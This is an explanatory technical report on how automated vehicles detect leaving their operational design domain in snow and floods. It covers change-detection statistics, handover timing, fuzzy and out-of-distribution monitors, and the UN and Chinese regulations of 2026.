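A second sensor that makes errors for different reasons helps more than extra frames from the first. Suppose a lidar test for snowflakes gives an alarm in 90 per cent of snow and 2 per cent of clear weather, and salt on the windscreen does not affect it. An alarm then multiplies the odds of snow by 45, raising the probability from 14 to 88 per cent. Spray from a lorry can trigger both sensors, though, so the probability would be lower in wet weather.

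### The cumulative-sum test

Light flurries at dusk give a weak signal on any one check, but weak signals add up. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) keeps a running total W of the evidence for a change:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₜ)/p₀(xₜ)))

Here xₜ is the reading at check t, p₁ is its probability in snow and p₀ is its probability in clear weather. Readings typical of snow raise the running total W, and those typical of clear weather lower it. The monitor reports an exit when W reaches a threshold b. Because W cannot fall below zero, ten hours of clear weather do not delay the detection of snow that follows.

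Suppose a detector raises an alarm on 60 per cent of checks in light snow and 20 per cent in clear weather. Each alarm adds ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.1 to the score, and each check without an alarm subtracts ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.7. In the run below, snow starts before check 5 and the threshold is 4.

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | clear | clear | clear | clear | snow | snow | snow | snow | snow | snow |
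| Detector | silent | fires | silent | silent | fires | fires | silent | fires | fires | fires |
| W | 0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

The effect of the false alarm at check 2 fades within two checks. The lack of an alarm at check 7 only delays the report, which comes at the sixth check in snow.

A threshold of b = 4 is far too low for a real car. If the checks are independent, the average number of checks before a false alarm is at least eᵇ, which is only about 55 for b = 4. The average delay is roughly b divided by the average gain per snowy check, which here is 0.6 × 1.1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.38. The table is based on one independent check per second.

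| Average time before a false exit, at least | Threshold b | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8.2 | 21 s |
| 100 hours | 12.8 | 34 s |
| 10,000 hours | 17.4 | 46 s |

According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a larger threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. Each hundredfold cut in false alarms adds only about 12 seconds to the delay. Even so, a vehicle at highway speed travels a kilometre during a 34-second delay.

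The statistician E. S. Page devised the test, and Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that as the limit on false alarms tightens, no other procedure has a substantially shorter worst-case delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, calls this the first optimality result for that problem. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* notes that this measure of delay is pessimistic because it assumes the least favourable readings before the change. In the snow example, those readings would leave the total at exactly zero when the first flakes fall.

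The theory also has a Bayesian branch, which treats the moment of change as random. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), the probability of a false alarm is not well defined if the moment is merely unknown, so engineers use the mean time to a false alarm instead. A car with a minute-by-minute forecast of the chance of snow could use the Bayesian version and limit the probability of a false alarm directly.

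The optimality results assume that p₀ and p₁ are known, and the simple form of the test also assumes independent readings. Raw video frames are not independent, so the test would fail quickly on them. With the salt film on the windscreen, every frame adds 1.1 to the total, which passes 12.8 after 12 frames, or 0.4 seconds. The car would report an exit on every salted road, regardless of the figures in the table. A developer can space out the checks, model how errors persist, or set the threshold from recorded drives instead of the formula.

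By choosing p₁, the developer also decides, perhaps without noticing, how much snow is enough to count. The total rises on average only when the detector fires on more than about 39 per cent of checks. In flurries so thin that it fires on only 30 per cent, the total falls by an average of 0.16 per check and reaches the threshold only by chance.

### Separate thresholds for leaving and re-entering

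Snow often comes in showers, so the optical range can cross a threshold repeatedly. Suppose the vehicle leaves its ODD when the optical range falls below 1 kilometre, and the averages for eight successive minutes are 1.2, 0.95, 1.1, 0.9, 1.05, 0.97, 1.3 and 1.6 kilometres. A monitor with one threshold reports three exits and three returns. If it requires 1.5 kilometres for re-entry, it reports one exit in the second minute and one return in the eighth.

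Probabilities also flicker. In the Bayes example, the probability of snow is 90 per cent after two alarms from the detector. One silent check lowers it to 31 per cent, and the next alarm raises it to 98 per cent. A monitor with a single threshold at 50 per cent would reverse its decision twice in two seconds.

In a level 3 car, flicker would make the system offer to drive whenever a shower pauses, then require the driver to take over again a minute later. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis, and thermostats use it for the same reason. The monitor can also require the better conditions to last for a set time, such as five minutes. At highway exits, it can use a map to prevent flicker by blocking re-entry after the car leaves by a ramp until it has passed an entrance.

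Because of the gap between the thresholds for leaving and re-entering, the feature can stay off while the car is inside its ODD, for example when the optical range is 1.2 kilometres after a shower. A wider gap reduces flicker but also reduces the hours of automated driving. It doesn't add missed ODD exits, because the threshold for leaving stays the same.

### The relative cost of a missed and a false exit

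Let p be the probability that the vehicle is outside its ODD, C_M the cost of a missed exit and C_F the cost of a false one. Reporting an exit has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_F, and carrying on has an expected cost of pC_M. Reporting is cheaper when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The table applies this to the detector from the Bayes example.

| Cost of a missed exit, relative to a false one | Report when p exceeds | With this detector |
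|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Report after two alarms |
| 10 | 9.1% | Report after two alarms, since one gives 8.7% |
| 100 | 1.0% | Report after one alarm |
| 1,000 | 0.0999% | Report before any alarm, since the starting probability is 0.1% |

The feature in the last row should be off unless something else, such as a forecast, first lowers the starting probability.

The formula treats the decision as final, but a monitor that checks every second can usually wait for one more reading. If a missed exit is 100 times as bad as a false one because the car drives in snow for 500 seconds, one more second in snow is only 0.2 times as bad as a false exit, and waiting is better until p reaches 1/1.2, or 83 per cent. That threshold is too high as a general rule, because waiting helps only if the next reading brings new information. When the windscreen is salty, it does not, and the car would wait for ever.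 The best threshold lies between 1 and 83 per cent, and is lower when new evidence arrives more slowly.

The harm from a false exit or a missed one is hard to estimate. A false exit can be more than a nuisance, because it may hand the car to someone who is not ready to drive or leave it stopped on a hard shoulder.

### Warnings based on a forecast

One alternative to a hard boundary is to warn the driver in two stages as the probability of leaving the ODD rises. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) describes a system that forecasts the ODD variables a few steps ahead, for example ten steps of half a second. At each step, the system computes the probability that the variables will then lie outside the ODD. It issues a standard warning when this probability passes a lower threshold and a critical warning when it passes a higher one.

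Their simplest forecasting model treats a variable as a random walk seen through measurement noise. Suppose the optical range can change by about 30 metres per step, the estimate of its current value has a standard error of 60 metres, and each measurement adds an error of 50. Ten steps ahead, the forecast has a standard error of

√(60² + 10 × 30² + 50²) = 123 metres

If the domain requires a range of at least 1,000 metres, the probability of leaving it within the forecast period is about 0.7 per cent when the estimated range is 1,300 metres, 11 per cent at 1,150 metres and 34 per cent at 1,050. With warning thresholds of 10 and 30 per cent, the driver gets the standard warning at 1,150 metres and the critical one at 1,050.

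Before handing over control in response to a critical warning, the system compares the expected utility of automated and manual driving, taking into account the driver's likely state of attention. If manual driving is better, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver is probably too distracted, the car enters an emergency mode and stops in a safe spot.

The system can also warn when a reading is very unlikely under its own forecast. This is useful at a tunnel exit, where a random-walk model cannot predict the snow outside.

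Ríos Insua and colleagues tested the scheme in 1,000 simulated drives, each on a single-lane road of 1,000 cells that could contain rocks or puddles. The car drove itself most of the time, and every crash happened in manual mode with a distracted driver. They then made the system hand over control less readily, by raising the probabilities of a rock or puddle needed for an alarm, and take it back sooner, by lowering the probability of distraction required. Simulated crashes and skids fell substantially because people drove less.

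Part of that result follows from the assumptions. The simulated sensors detect rocks three cells ahead and puddles one cell ahead "without confusion", so the experiment tests forecasting and handover but not noisy detection. The scheme also uses the same critical threshold for leaving automated driving and for allowing it again, so it would switch back and forth if the probability stayed close to that threshold.

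As puddles became more common, the average utility of a trip first fell, because the system handed over more often, sometimes to a distracted driver. Beyond a certain point utility rose again, because the system more often estimated that the driver would do worse than it would, and kept control. Ríos Insua and colleagues call this a fundamental dilemma of level 3 and level 4 driving.

Two levels of warning give the driver time, but they require two thresholds instead of one. Ríos Insua and colleagues treat both thresholds as given and leave optimising them to later research. The forecast also needs a set of permitted values, so someone must first set the limit of 1,000 metres.

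### Graded membership

A second approach uses fuzzy logic, in which a condition can belong to a category to a degree between 0 and 1. An optical range above 3 kilometres might have a membership of 0 in "snow", one below 1 kilometre a membership of 1, and one of 2 kilometres a membership of 0.5. A membership of 0.5 differs from a 50 per cent chance of snow, because membership describes the vagueness of the word and probability describes uncertainty about the measurement. A car can therefore be 99 per cent certain that the weather is half snowy.

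*Fuzzy-Logic and Deep Learning for Environmental Condition-Aware Road Surface Classification* (2025) uses fuzzy logic to choose between sunny, rainy, foggy, night and day from wind speed, temperature, humidity, light and a rain sensor. On its wind scale from 0 to 10, "low" applies fully up to 3 and fades to nothing at 5, while "medium" starts at 3 and peaks at 5, so a wind of 4 is half low and half medium. The temperature scale starts at 0, and snow is not among the outputs. The grades make the transitions smooth, but somebody chose these numbers, and different ones would change the conditions under which the system selects "rainy".

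Graded membership for ODDs builds on *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), which divides the ODD into small fragments with precise limits, called μODDs, such as flat dry pavement or ice. Engineers can prove that the car keeps a safe distance within each fragment. The remaining uncertainty is whether the right fragment is active. The logic that switches between fragments has to allow for this, and can switch early, for example by slowing the car before a bridge in near-freezing weather.

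Switching at once can itself be dangerous. The proofs use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances. For two cars at the same speed v, and leaving out a term for acceleration during the response time, the following distance is

d = vρ + v²/(2b_own) − v²/(2b_front)

where ρ is the response time, b_own the braking that the following car can guarantee and b_front the hardest braking of the car ahead. At 25 metres per second with a response time of half a second, take 6 and 8 metres per second squared for a dry road and 2.5 and 4 for a snowy one. The safe distance is 26 metres on the dry road and 59 on the snowy one. A car that was safe a moment ago is suddenly 34 metres too close, and if it drops back at 2 metres per second, it stays too close for 17 seconds.

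*Fuzzy Interpretation of Operational Design Domains in Autonomous Driving* (Salvi, Weiss and colleagues, 2022) lets the car adapt smoothly as it passes from one fragment to the next. One way is to weight each parameter by membership. With a snow membership of 0.5, the braking values in the example become 4.25 and 6, and the safe distance becomes 34 metres. If the snow thickens over a minute, the car opens the gap by driving about half a metre per second slower, which the passengers would hardly notice.

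The team tested this in simulations of one vehicle following another through changing weather. The car handled the changes safely and had more room to optimise utility, such as travel time or comfort. In a companion paper, *Safety Implications of Runtime Adaptation to Changing Operating Conditions* (2022), they compared the two methods and found that hard switches could lead to critical situations, while gradual adaptation kept a safe distance during the transition. Both results concern how a car should behave in changing weather and do not establish how reliably it can recognise that weather.

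Blending is safe only if the road changes as gradually as the membership. On a road half covered in snow, the next patch may be ice, where the car can brake at perhaps 1 metre per second squared instead of the blended 4.25. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* therefore requires at least one fragment that can handle the worst ice, and treats the choice between a cautious fragment for pure ice and a less cautious one for patchy ice as an engineering trade-off.

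Graded membership prevents abrupt changes in behaviour, for example by letting a car keep a 34-metre gap in half-snowy weather. But a transition demand is either issued or not, so someone must still choose when to stop. *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, from the team's institute, Fraunhofer, bases the decision to continue or carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre on two thresholds: whether the car can still brake hard enough to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, and how long it needs to get back to a safe distance. These are still sharp cut-offs, but they are better than one based on the word "snowy" because engineers can derive both from physics and the safety standard ISO 26262.

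*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) presents ten learned fuzzy rules that predict when an object detector is unreliable, and converts them into conditional ODD statements in the style of ISO 34503. The resulting specification names the permitted weather conditions, including snow, and requires a separate monitor to detect an ODD exit.

### Detectors of unfamiliar input

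A third group of methods doesn't test for a named condition such as snow, so it needs no definition of one. An out-of-distribution detector compares the current input with the data on which a network was trained, and raises an alarm when the input is too different.

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a detector of unfamiliar images that uses conformal prediction to control its false-alarm rate. In the basic form of conformal prediction, the developer sets aside some familiar images and scores how unusual each one is. If a new image is more unusual than all but 4 of 999 of them, its p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5 per cent. A detector that raises an alarm when the p-value is below 1 per cent will do so on about 1 per cent of familiar images, whatever network it uses. Cai and Koutsoukos report very few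 false positives and a short delay in simulation. At 30 frames per second, though, a 1 per cent rate means 18 false alarms a minute, so such a detector also has to combine evidence from several frames, and errors that repeat from frame to frame remain a problem.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tested how far the limits of the ODD and those of the training data diverge, using a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD was a cone of permitted positions and attitudes. Its experiments contain a mismatch in each direction:

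- Familiar but outside the ODD. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, or 64 per cent, lay inside the cone. A detector trained on the full set would treat the other 36 per cent as normal. A car maker who collects pictures of heavy snow but excludes it from the ODD would have the same problem, and the detector would miss the exit.
- Inside the ODD but unfamiliar. Blurring an image or adding noise did not change the aircraft's recorded position and attitude, so the ODD monitor could not detect the damage. In a car, condensation on a camera lens on a dry, clear day would be similar.

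The researchers removed the images outside the cone before training. They then tested three monitors on 2,212 new images, of which the network got 20.2 per cent wrong. One monitor checked whether an image fell inside the cone, one compared brightness and three other image properties with the training data, and one tracked the network's internal values. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

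| Monitor | Wrong results rejected, share of all images | Correct results rejected, share of all images | Error rate among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors and rejected more than three correct results for each error they caught. The paper concludes that the resulting availability is too low for safety-critical use.

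A monitor that rejected images at random would have an error rate of 20 per cent in the last column. The ODD monitor and the simple detector of unfamiliar input did barely better. In this experiment, leaving the ODD was almost no help in predicting whether the network was about to fail. This does not make the boundary useless, but it is a reason not to use the boundary to predict the errors of a single component.

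The detector of unfamiliar input performed unevenly on damaged images. With mild noise, it rejected almost every image, including the 68 per cent that the network got right. With a medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6 per cent of images, but the detector caught errors on only 6 per cent. This detector checks four properties separately, and more elaborate ones might do better.

The evidence comes from synthetic images of runways, and roads are more varied. In *Domain Transfer of ODD Monitoring from Aviation to Automotive*, Jünger, Torens and colleagues (2025) have begun to apply such monitoring to cars, starting with fog.

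Some methods combine the two kinds of boundary. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* derives the region of permitted conditions from data, on the grounds that the links between weather and other parameters are almost impossible to define beforehand. It gives each point a graded affinity to the region, which must be consistent with data known to lie outside it. The boundary still depends on which data someone labelled as outside.

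For snow, a detector of unfamiliar input works best as a reason for caution, used alongside a rule about the weather itself. If the detector fires in clear weather, the vehicle may need to slow down or check its sensors, but it would be wrong to log an ODD exit. The detector may also not fire in heavy snow if the network was trained on plenty of it, and then only the rule about visibility and snow cover can detect the exit.

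## How early the boundary must be detected, and what the vehicle then does

How early a vehicle must detect a boundary depends on what it has to do before it gets there. A driverless taxi only has to stop somewhere safe, while a level 3 car must also leave time for a handover that may fail.

### Planned and unplanned events

The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, No. 157, sets different handover rules for planned and unplanned events. A planned event, such as a highway exit, is one the system knows about in advance, for example from the moment the driver switches it on. The system must issue the transition demand early enough that, if the driver does not respond, the minimal risk manoeuvre can stop the car before the event.

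An unplanned event is very likely to happen at some point, but the system does not know about it in advance. Examples are roadworks, bad weather, approaching emergency vehicles, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. The system must issue the transition demand when it detects the event, and the regulation gives no minimum distance. Because the requirement applies only from detection, a car that drives a kilometre into snow before detecting it still complies if it then issues the demand immediately.

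Forecast snow fits neither definition exactly. If a weather service predicts snow on a pass 40 kilometres ahead, the system has advance but uncertain warning, yet the regulation lists bad weather as unplanned. A maker can therefore ignore the forecast and have the system respond only once it snows. French law is stricter. According to DGITM (2022), the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility, the traffic code requires a takeover request when the system anticipates that its conditions of use will probably no longer be met.

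After the demand, the same steps follow for both kinds of event:

1. The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Its own screens stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving.
2. After four seconds at the latest, the warning becomes stronger and must include something the driver can feel.
3. The system keeps driving. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it, for instance because a vehicle is blocking the lane.
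4. If the driver has not taken over, the minimal risk manoeuvre begins, at the earliest ten seconds after the demand. The system aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.
5. The car stops, switches the system off and leaves its hazard lights on. It does not move again without the driver, who has to restart the car before using the system again.

The system may skip the ten seconds only after a severe failure of the system or the vehicle. The regulation's examples are the loss of an electronic control unit, the power supply or the brakes, none of which covers a snowstorm. If the car detects snow late, it must therefore keep driving outside its ODD for at least ten seconds, unless the driver takes over. It can still brake hard at any time to avoid a collision.

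The driver may also be slower than the rule assumes. The system must check that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking or head movements, but those signs may be up to 30 seconds old. If it detects no new signs in that time, it warns the driver for up to 15 seconds before it issues a transition demand. A driver who dozed off 20 seconds before the snow began could therefore still count as available when the demand comes.

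### Calculating the lead distance

The lead distance is how far before the boundary the vehicle must detect it. For a car that has to hand over or stop, this is the sum of the distance covered before the monitor reports the boundary, the distance covered during the time allowed for the driver to respond, and the braking distance.

D = v(τ + T) + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, τ the detection delay, T the time the driver gets and a the braking rate. With no detection delay, T = 10 seconds and a = 4 metres per second squared, a car at 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second) covers 361 metres before it starts braking and 163 metres while braking, or 524 metres in all. At 60 km/h the total is 201 metres.

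Snow reduces grip, and if the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, the braking distance doubles. The last column of the table adds a detection delay of 34 seconds, which the cumulative-sum test needed to keep false reports of light snow to one per 100 hours.

| Speed | Braking rate | Driver's ten seconds | Braking | Lead distance | With 34 s detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
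| 60 km/h | 4 m/s² | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 768 m |
| 60 km/h | 2 m/s² | 167 m | 69 m | 236 m | 803 m |
| 130 km/h | 4 m/s² | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 1,752 m |
| 130 km/h | 2 m/s² | 361 m | 326 m | 687 m | 1,915 m |

At 130 km/h, a vehicle travels 36 metres during each second of delay. The 34-second delay adds more than three times the braking distance on snow, so a faster detector would help far more than better tyres.

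These lead distances assume that the system keeps its speed during the ten seconds. In that case they are minimums, because the regulation requires at least ten seconds before the manoeuvre and the system should aim not to brake harder than 4 metres per second squared. A manufacturer that gives the driver 20 seconds needs 885 metres at 130 km/h instead of 524.

The system can shorten the distance by slowing down while it waits, which it is permitted to do. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared during the ten seconds, it covers 311 metres and slows to 94 km/h. Stopping takes another 85 metres, for a total of 396 metres. Slowing down before the demand helps even more. At 80 km/h on snow the lead distance is 346 metres, about half the figure for 130 km/h. A car that slows on weak evidence of snow therefore has more time if the evidence turns out to be right.

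### Which boundaries need a map or a forecast

Long-range automotive lidar and radar typically detect vehicles at 200 to 300 metres, and cameras read lane markings over a much shorter distance. A car travelling at 130 km/h that first detects a boundary 250 metres ahead reaches it in seven seconds, before the driver's ten seconds to take over have passed. If the driver did not respond, the car would stop 274 metres beyond the boundary.

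The original version of the United Nations regulation required a forward detection range of only 46 metres at 60 km/h, less than a quarter of the 201 metres in the table. A car that first detected a boundary 46 metres ahead would stop about 155 metres past it if nobody took over.

On snow, 46 metres may be too short even to stop before an obstacle. Braking at 2 metres per second squared, a car can stop within 46 metres only from about 49 km/h or less. The current regulation covers such cases by requiring the system to limit its speed to what its sensors and the conditions allow. From any speed it selects, the system must be able to stop before a blockage in its lane. Above 60 km/h it must also be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

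The map gives the distance to a highway exit kilometres in advance. A sign can substitute for the map but gives less warning. In the earlier example, the sign stood 1,000 metres before the nose and the exit lane began at 250 metres, which leaves 750 metres between them. That is enough for the 524 metres needed on a dry road. On snow, the margin would be only 63 metres, which a car at 130 km/h covers in less than two seconds, so the system would have to read the sign almost at once.

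The vehicle also has to get the locations of permanent lane drops and the end of a highway from the map, and the locations of roadworks from a recent update or a vehicle ahead.

Snow differs from cones because it rarely begins like a wall. A maker can set the limit of the ODD well short of the conditions in which the system starts to fail, and use the margin to hand over. If the optical range falls by r metres per second, the margin must be at least

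M = r(τ + T + v/a)

where v/a is the time needed to stop. At 130 km/h on snow, with a 34-second detection delay, the bracket comes to 34 + 10 + 18 = 62 seconds. If the optical range falls by 100 metres a minute, the car needs a margin of 103 metres. A system that works down to 800 metres could then safely have a limit of 1 kilometre. In a squall that cuts the range by 600 metres a minute, the margin would have to be 620 metres, and the same system would run out of usable visibility before it had stopped.

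Onboard sensors can be enough for snow that thickens slowly, if the maker has built in a margin and tested the system within that margin. A car needs a warning from an outside source before it meets a squall or leaves a tunnel into a snowy valley.

### Choosing a response

The Conference of European Directors of Roads (CEDR), an association of road authorities, points out that the earlier information arrives, the more responses are possible. It classes these as operational, tactical and strategic. For snow, braking is an operational response, moving to the right-hand lane or leaving at the next exit is tactical, and choosing another route before reaching a mountain pass is strategic. With two hours' notice the car can do any of these, but with 200 metres' notice it can only brake.

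The table gives the notice each response needs at 130 km/h, with no detection delay.

| Response | When it fits | Notice needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down and lengthen the gap | The ODD allows the condition at a lower speed | About 200 m to slow to 80 km/h at 2 m/s² | Faster traffic comes up from behind |
| Hand over to the driver | A driver is in the seat, awake and able to drive in the conditions | 524 m, or 687 m on snow | The driver may take over badly or not at all |
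| Leave at the next exit | The system can drive on the ramp and beyond it | Up to the distance between exits | The ramp may be in worse condition than the highway |
| Stop on the hard shoulder | There is a shoulder, and the car can change lanes | 163 m, plus the lane change | People in the car are stranded beside fast traffic |
| Stop in the lane | Nothing else is possible | 163 m, or 326 m on snow | Vehicles behind may hit the car |

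**Slowing down** is the only response that may keep the car inside its ODD, and it can work if the ODD's limits depend on speed. Whether it is enough also depends on the traffic. The maker can judge this by Fraunhofer's two thresholds, one for braking capacity and one for the time needed to get back to a safe distance.

The car in the previous section was following another at 25 metres per second, with a dry-road gap of 26 metres, when the road turned snowy. If the car ahead brakes as hard as the snow allows, at 4 metres per second squared, the automated car has to brake at 3.4 to avoid hitting it. It can only guarantee 2.5, so it fails the braking test until it has a longer gap. Opening that gap takes 17 seconds if the car drops back at 2 metres per second relative to the car ahead, and about 7 seconds at 5 metres per second. A maker who accepts ten seconds of exposure would require a minimal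 risk manoeuvre in the first case and let the car continue in the second. The calculation is only as accurate as the car's estimate of grip, which is based on little evidence until the car brakes.

A handover in snow gives the driver control just as driving becomes hard. A driver who has been reading for an hour has no feel for the road surface. Handing over ten kilometres earlier, on a dry road, would be much easier, which is the best argument for treating forecast snow as a planned event.

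**Leaving at the next exit** needs the most notice. If exits are 8 kilometres apart, a car travelling at 130 km/h may need warning of snow almost four minutes before reaching it. A system approved under Regulation No. 157 normally has to leave this manoeuvre to the driver, as with planned exits. For driverless trucks and taxis it is often the best choice, since a car park is a safer place to stop than a hard shoulder.

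When the car stops as a last resort, the regulation requires it to choose the area that reduces the risk most under the circumstances. The possible areas range from the emergency lane to the car's own lane. If snow hides the markings, the car follows a path based on the surrounding traffic and the road. During the first three seconds of the manoeuvre, it normally may not start a lane change, but it may if the hard shoulder is about to end.

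### When the car stops for nothing

A monitor that reports a false exit from the domain may cause the car to stop on an open highway where it could have continued. In a level 3 car, this happens only if the driver also fails to respond to the takeover demand. If a monitor reports one false exit in 100 hours and drivers fail to respond to one demand in 1,000, a needless stop happens once in 100,000 hours. A million cars that each drive themselves for 200 hours a year would then make 2,000 such stops annually.

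The danger of each stop depends on how soon other drivers see the car. In clear weather on a straight road, they can see it from several hundred metres away. But if a truck just ahead of a driver changes lanes at the last moment, that driver may first see the stopped car from only 60 metres away. At 130 km/h, the driver would cover 54 of those metres in the 1.5 seconds they may need to react.

Stopping in real snow can be worse. Suppose visibility is 100 metres and traffic is moving at 80 km/h. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared would hit a stopped car at about 54 km/h. So a minimal risk manoeuvre does not remove the risk, and a vehicle that correctly detects an ODD exit can still be in a crash if it does so too late to do anything but stop in its lane.

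A driverless car has no one on board to take over, so it stops needlessly whenever a false report that it has left its domain calls for a stop. A remote employee may be able to release the car, but the traffic behind it has to wait until then. If heavy rain triggers the same false report in many cars at once, they can block several streets, including ones that ambulances need.

Makers can reduce this harm by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Slowing from 130 to 110 km/h does little harm if the alarm is false, and the car can speed up again as soon as the evidence weakens. A transition demand under Regulation No. 157 cannot be cancelled in this way. It therefore makes sense for the car to slow down on an early, uncertain signal and to demand a handover only on a firmer one. However, "upon detection" sets no deadline for the handover, so a maker could let the car keep driving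 slowly through thickening snow while it collects evidence.

### The 2026 UN rules on automated driving

Regulation No. 157 covers only lane keeping systems on highways. In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems (ADS) in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. UN Regulation No. 185 provides for type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle type before sale and other participating countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 sets parallel requirements for countries such as the United States. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory then starts the process of putting all or part of Regulation No. 26 into national law, and must explain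 in writing if it decides it cannot.

The new rules distinguish features that need a fallback user, a person who takes over on request, from features that do not. If a fallback user fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT. The minimal risk manoeuvre in Regulation No. 157 achieves roughly the same thing. A British paper for the UN working group lists ODD exits, collisions, faults, remote termination and failed handovers among the reasons for a mitigated risk condition, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

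The drafts also differ from the older regulation in how safety is proved. The Japanese co-chair of the working group explained in March 2026 that they rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests (session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The maker therefore has to argue that its system recognises the limits of its ODD in time, and the authority has to judge that argument.

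This suits rules that cover everything from small cars to buses and heavy trucks, since a 40-tonne truck and a city taxi should not have the same lead distance. But two authorities could then accept different detection delays for the same kind of snow, and a buyer would have no simple figure to compare.

According to a proposed passage summarised in the accompanying guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition but not how or where. The vehicle should come to a full stop with its parking brake on. It could, for example, stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the highway, or drive to the nearest parking space. An earlier proposal would have left this explanation out because experts had not fully worked out how fallback differs between vehicles with a fallback user and those without one.

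A May 2026 amendment, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026), gives a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared next to the fallback entries in an annex of the global regulation. Regulation No. 157 contains the same figure.

Negotiators have also argued over what counts as driving outside the ODD. A proposed change to the guidance replaces "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions" and refers to an ADS feature instead of the whole ADS (GlobalAutoRegs). The second change matters for a car with several features, because the highway feature may leave its ODD at the end of a ramp just as the city feature enters its own, and the car can keep driving.

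How a vehicle should respond to a late detection is still in dispute. In autumn 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, proposed several changes to the handover rules, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. One would require the vehicle to go straight to a mitigated risk condition, without starting a handover, if there is too little time for a transition. Regulation No. 157 instead requires a car that detects snow late to start a handover and wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop.

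The proposal has a clear advantage when the car can no longer detect the road. Its drawback is that the car also stops when an alert driver could have taken over in three seconds. The proposal also depends heavily on the car's estimate of the remaining time, which is poor for snow.

Two more of these proposals would change the driver's experience before an ODD exit. The first would let the vehicle give notice of a coming handover without that notice counting as the start of the handover. This would be very useful when snow is forecast, because the system could warn the driver 20 kilometres ahead and issue the binding demand later. The second would require the vehicle to suspend any non-driving activities that it had provided or permitted only because the feature was active. Regulation No. 157 already requires this for on-board displays.

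The guidance will not settle these points soon. The responsible working party asked for it to go to the World Forum in November 2026, and it could be adopted in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)). It also creates no new obligations, so manufacturers could depart from it.

China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, if the fallback user of a level 3 system does not take over, the vehicle must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes while doing so, rather than only stop where it is.

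### Waymo and flooded roads

An operator whose vehicles cannot reliably recognise a limit can recall them or pause service, and Waymo did both because of flooding. One of its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the company recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, separately from its recall over construction zones. In May 2026, while still working on the problem, Waymo paused its service in Texas.

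The main difficulty was probably recognising that the water was too deep, rather than having enough distance to stop. A driverless car does not have to wait ten seconds for a human to take over, so at 40 km/h it needs only about 15 metres to stop at 4 metres per second squared, and perhaps 30 on a slippery road. Its sensors reach much further than that. But in a camera image, water looks like a shiny surface whether it is 5 centimetres deep or 50. Still water also reflects much of a lidar beam away from the car, so the sensor may get few points from the surface and none from the road below.

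A car can estimate how deep floodwater is by comparing the water's edge with a map of the road's height. If the water touches the kerb at a point 40 centimetres above the lowest part of the road, it is about 40 centimetres deep at that lowest part. This method needs an accurate height map and a clear view of the water's edge, and it fails if the flood has washed the road away.

During San Francisco's storms of November 2026, the company took its cars off the road twice. On the 18th it did so only after water had reached some of them, and five days later it did so because of a forecast. The second pause replaced a semantic boundary, "not on a flooded road", with a limit of place and time that ruled out rides in the region until the storm had passed. Cars can apply such a limit without error because they need only a map, a clock and a message from the operator.

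Pausing the service for a storm also cancels harmless trips. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 trips on a normal day, and a storm would put deep water in the way of 2 per cent of them. Pausing for the whole day prevents 200 dangerous trips but cancels 9,800 harmless ones. Passengers then have to find another way to travel in bad weather, when buses and taxis are busiest.

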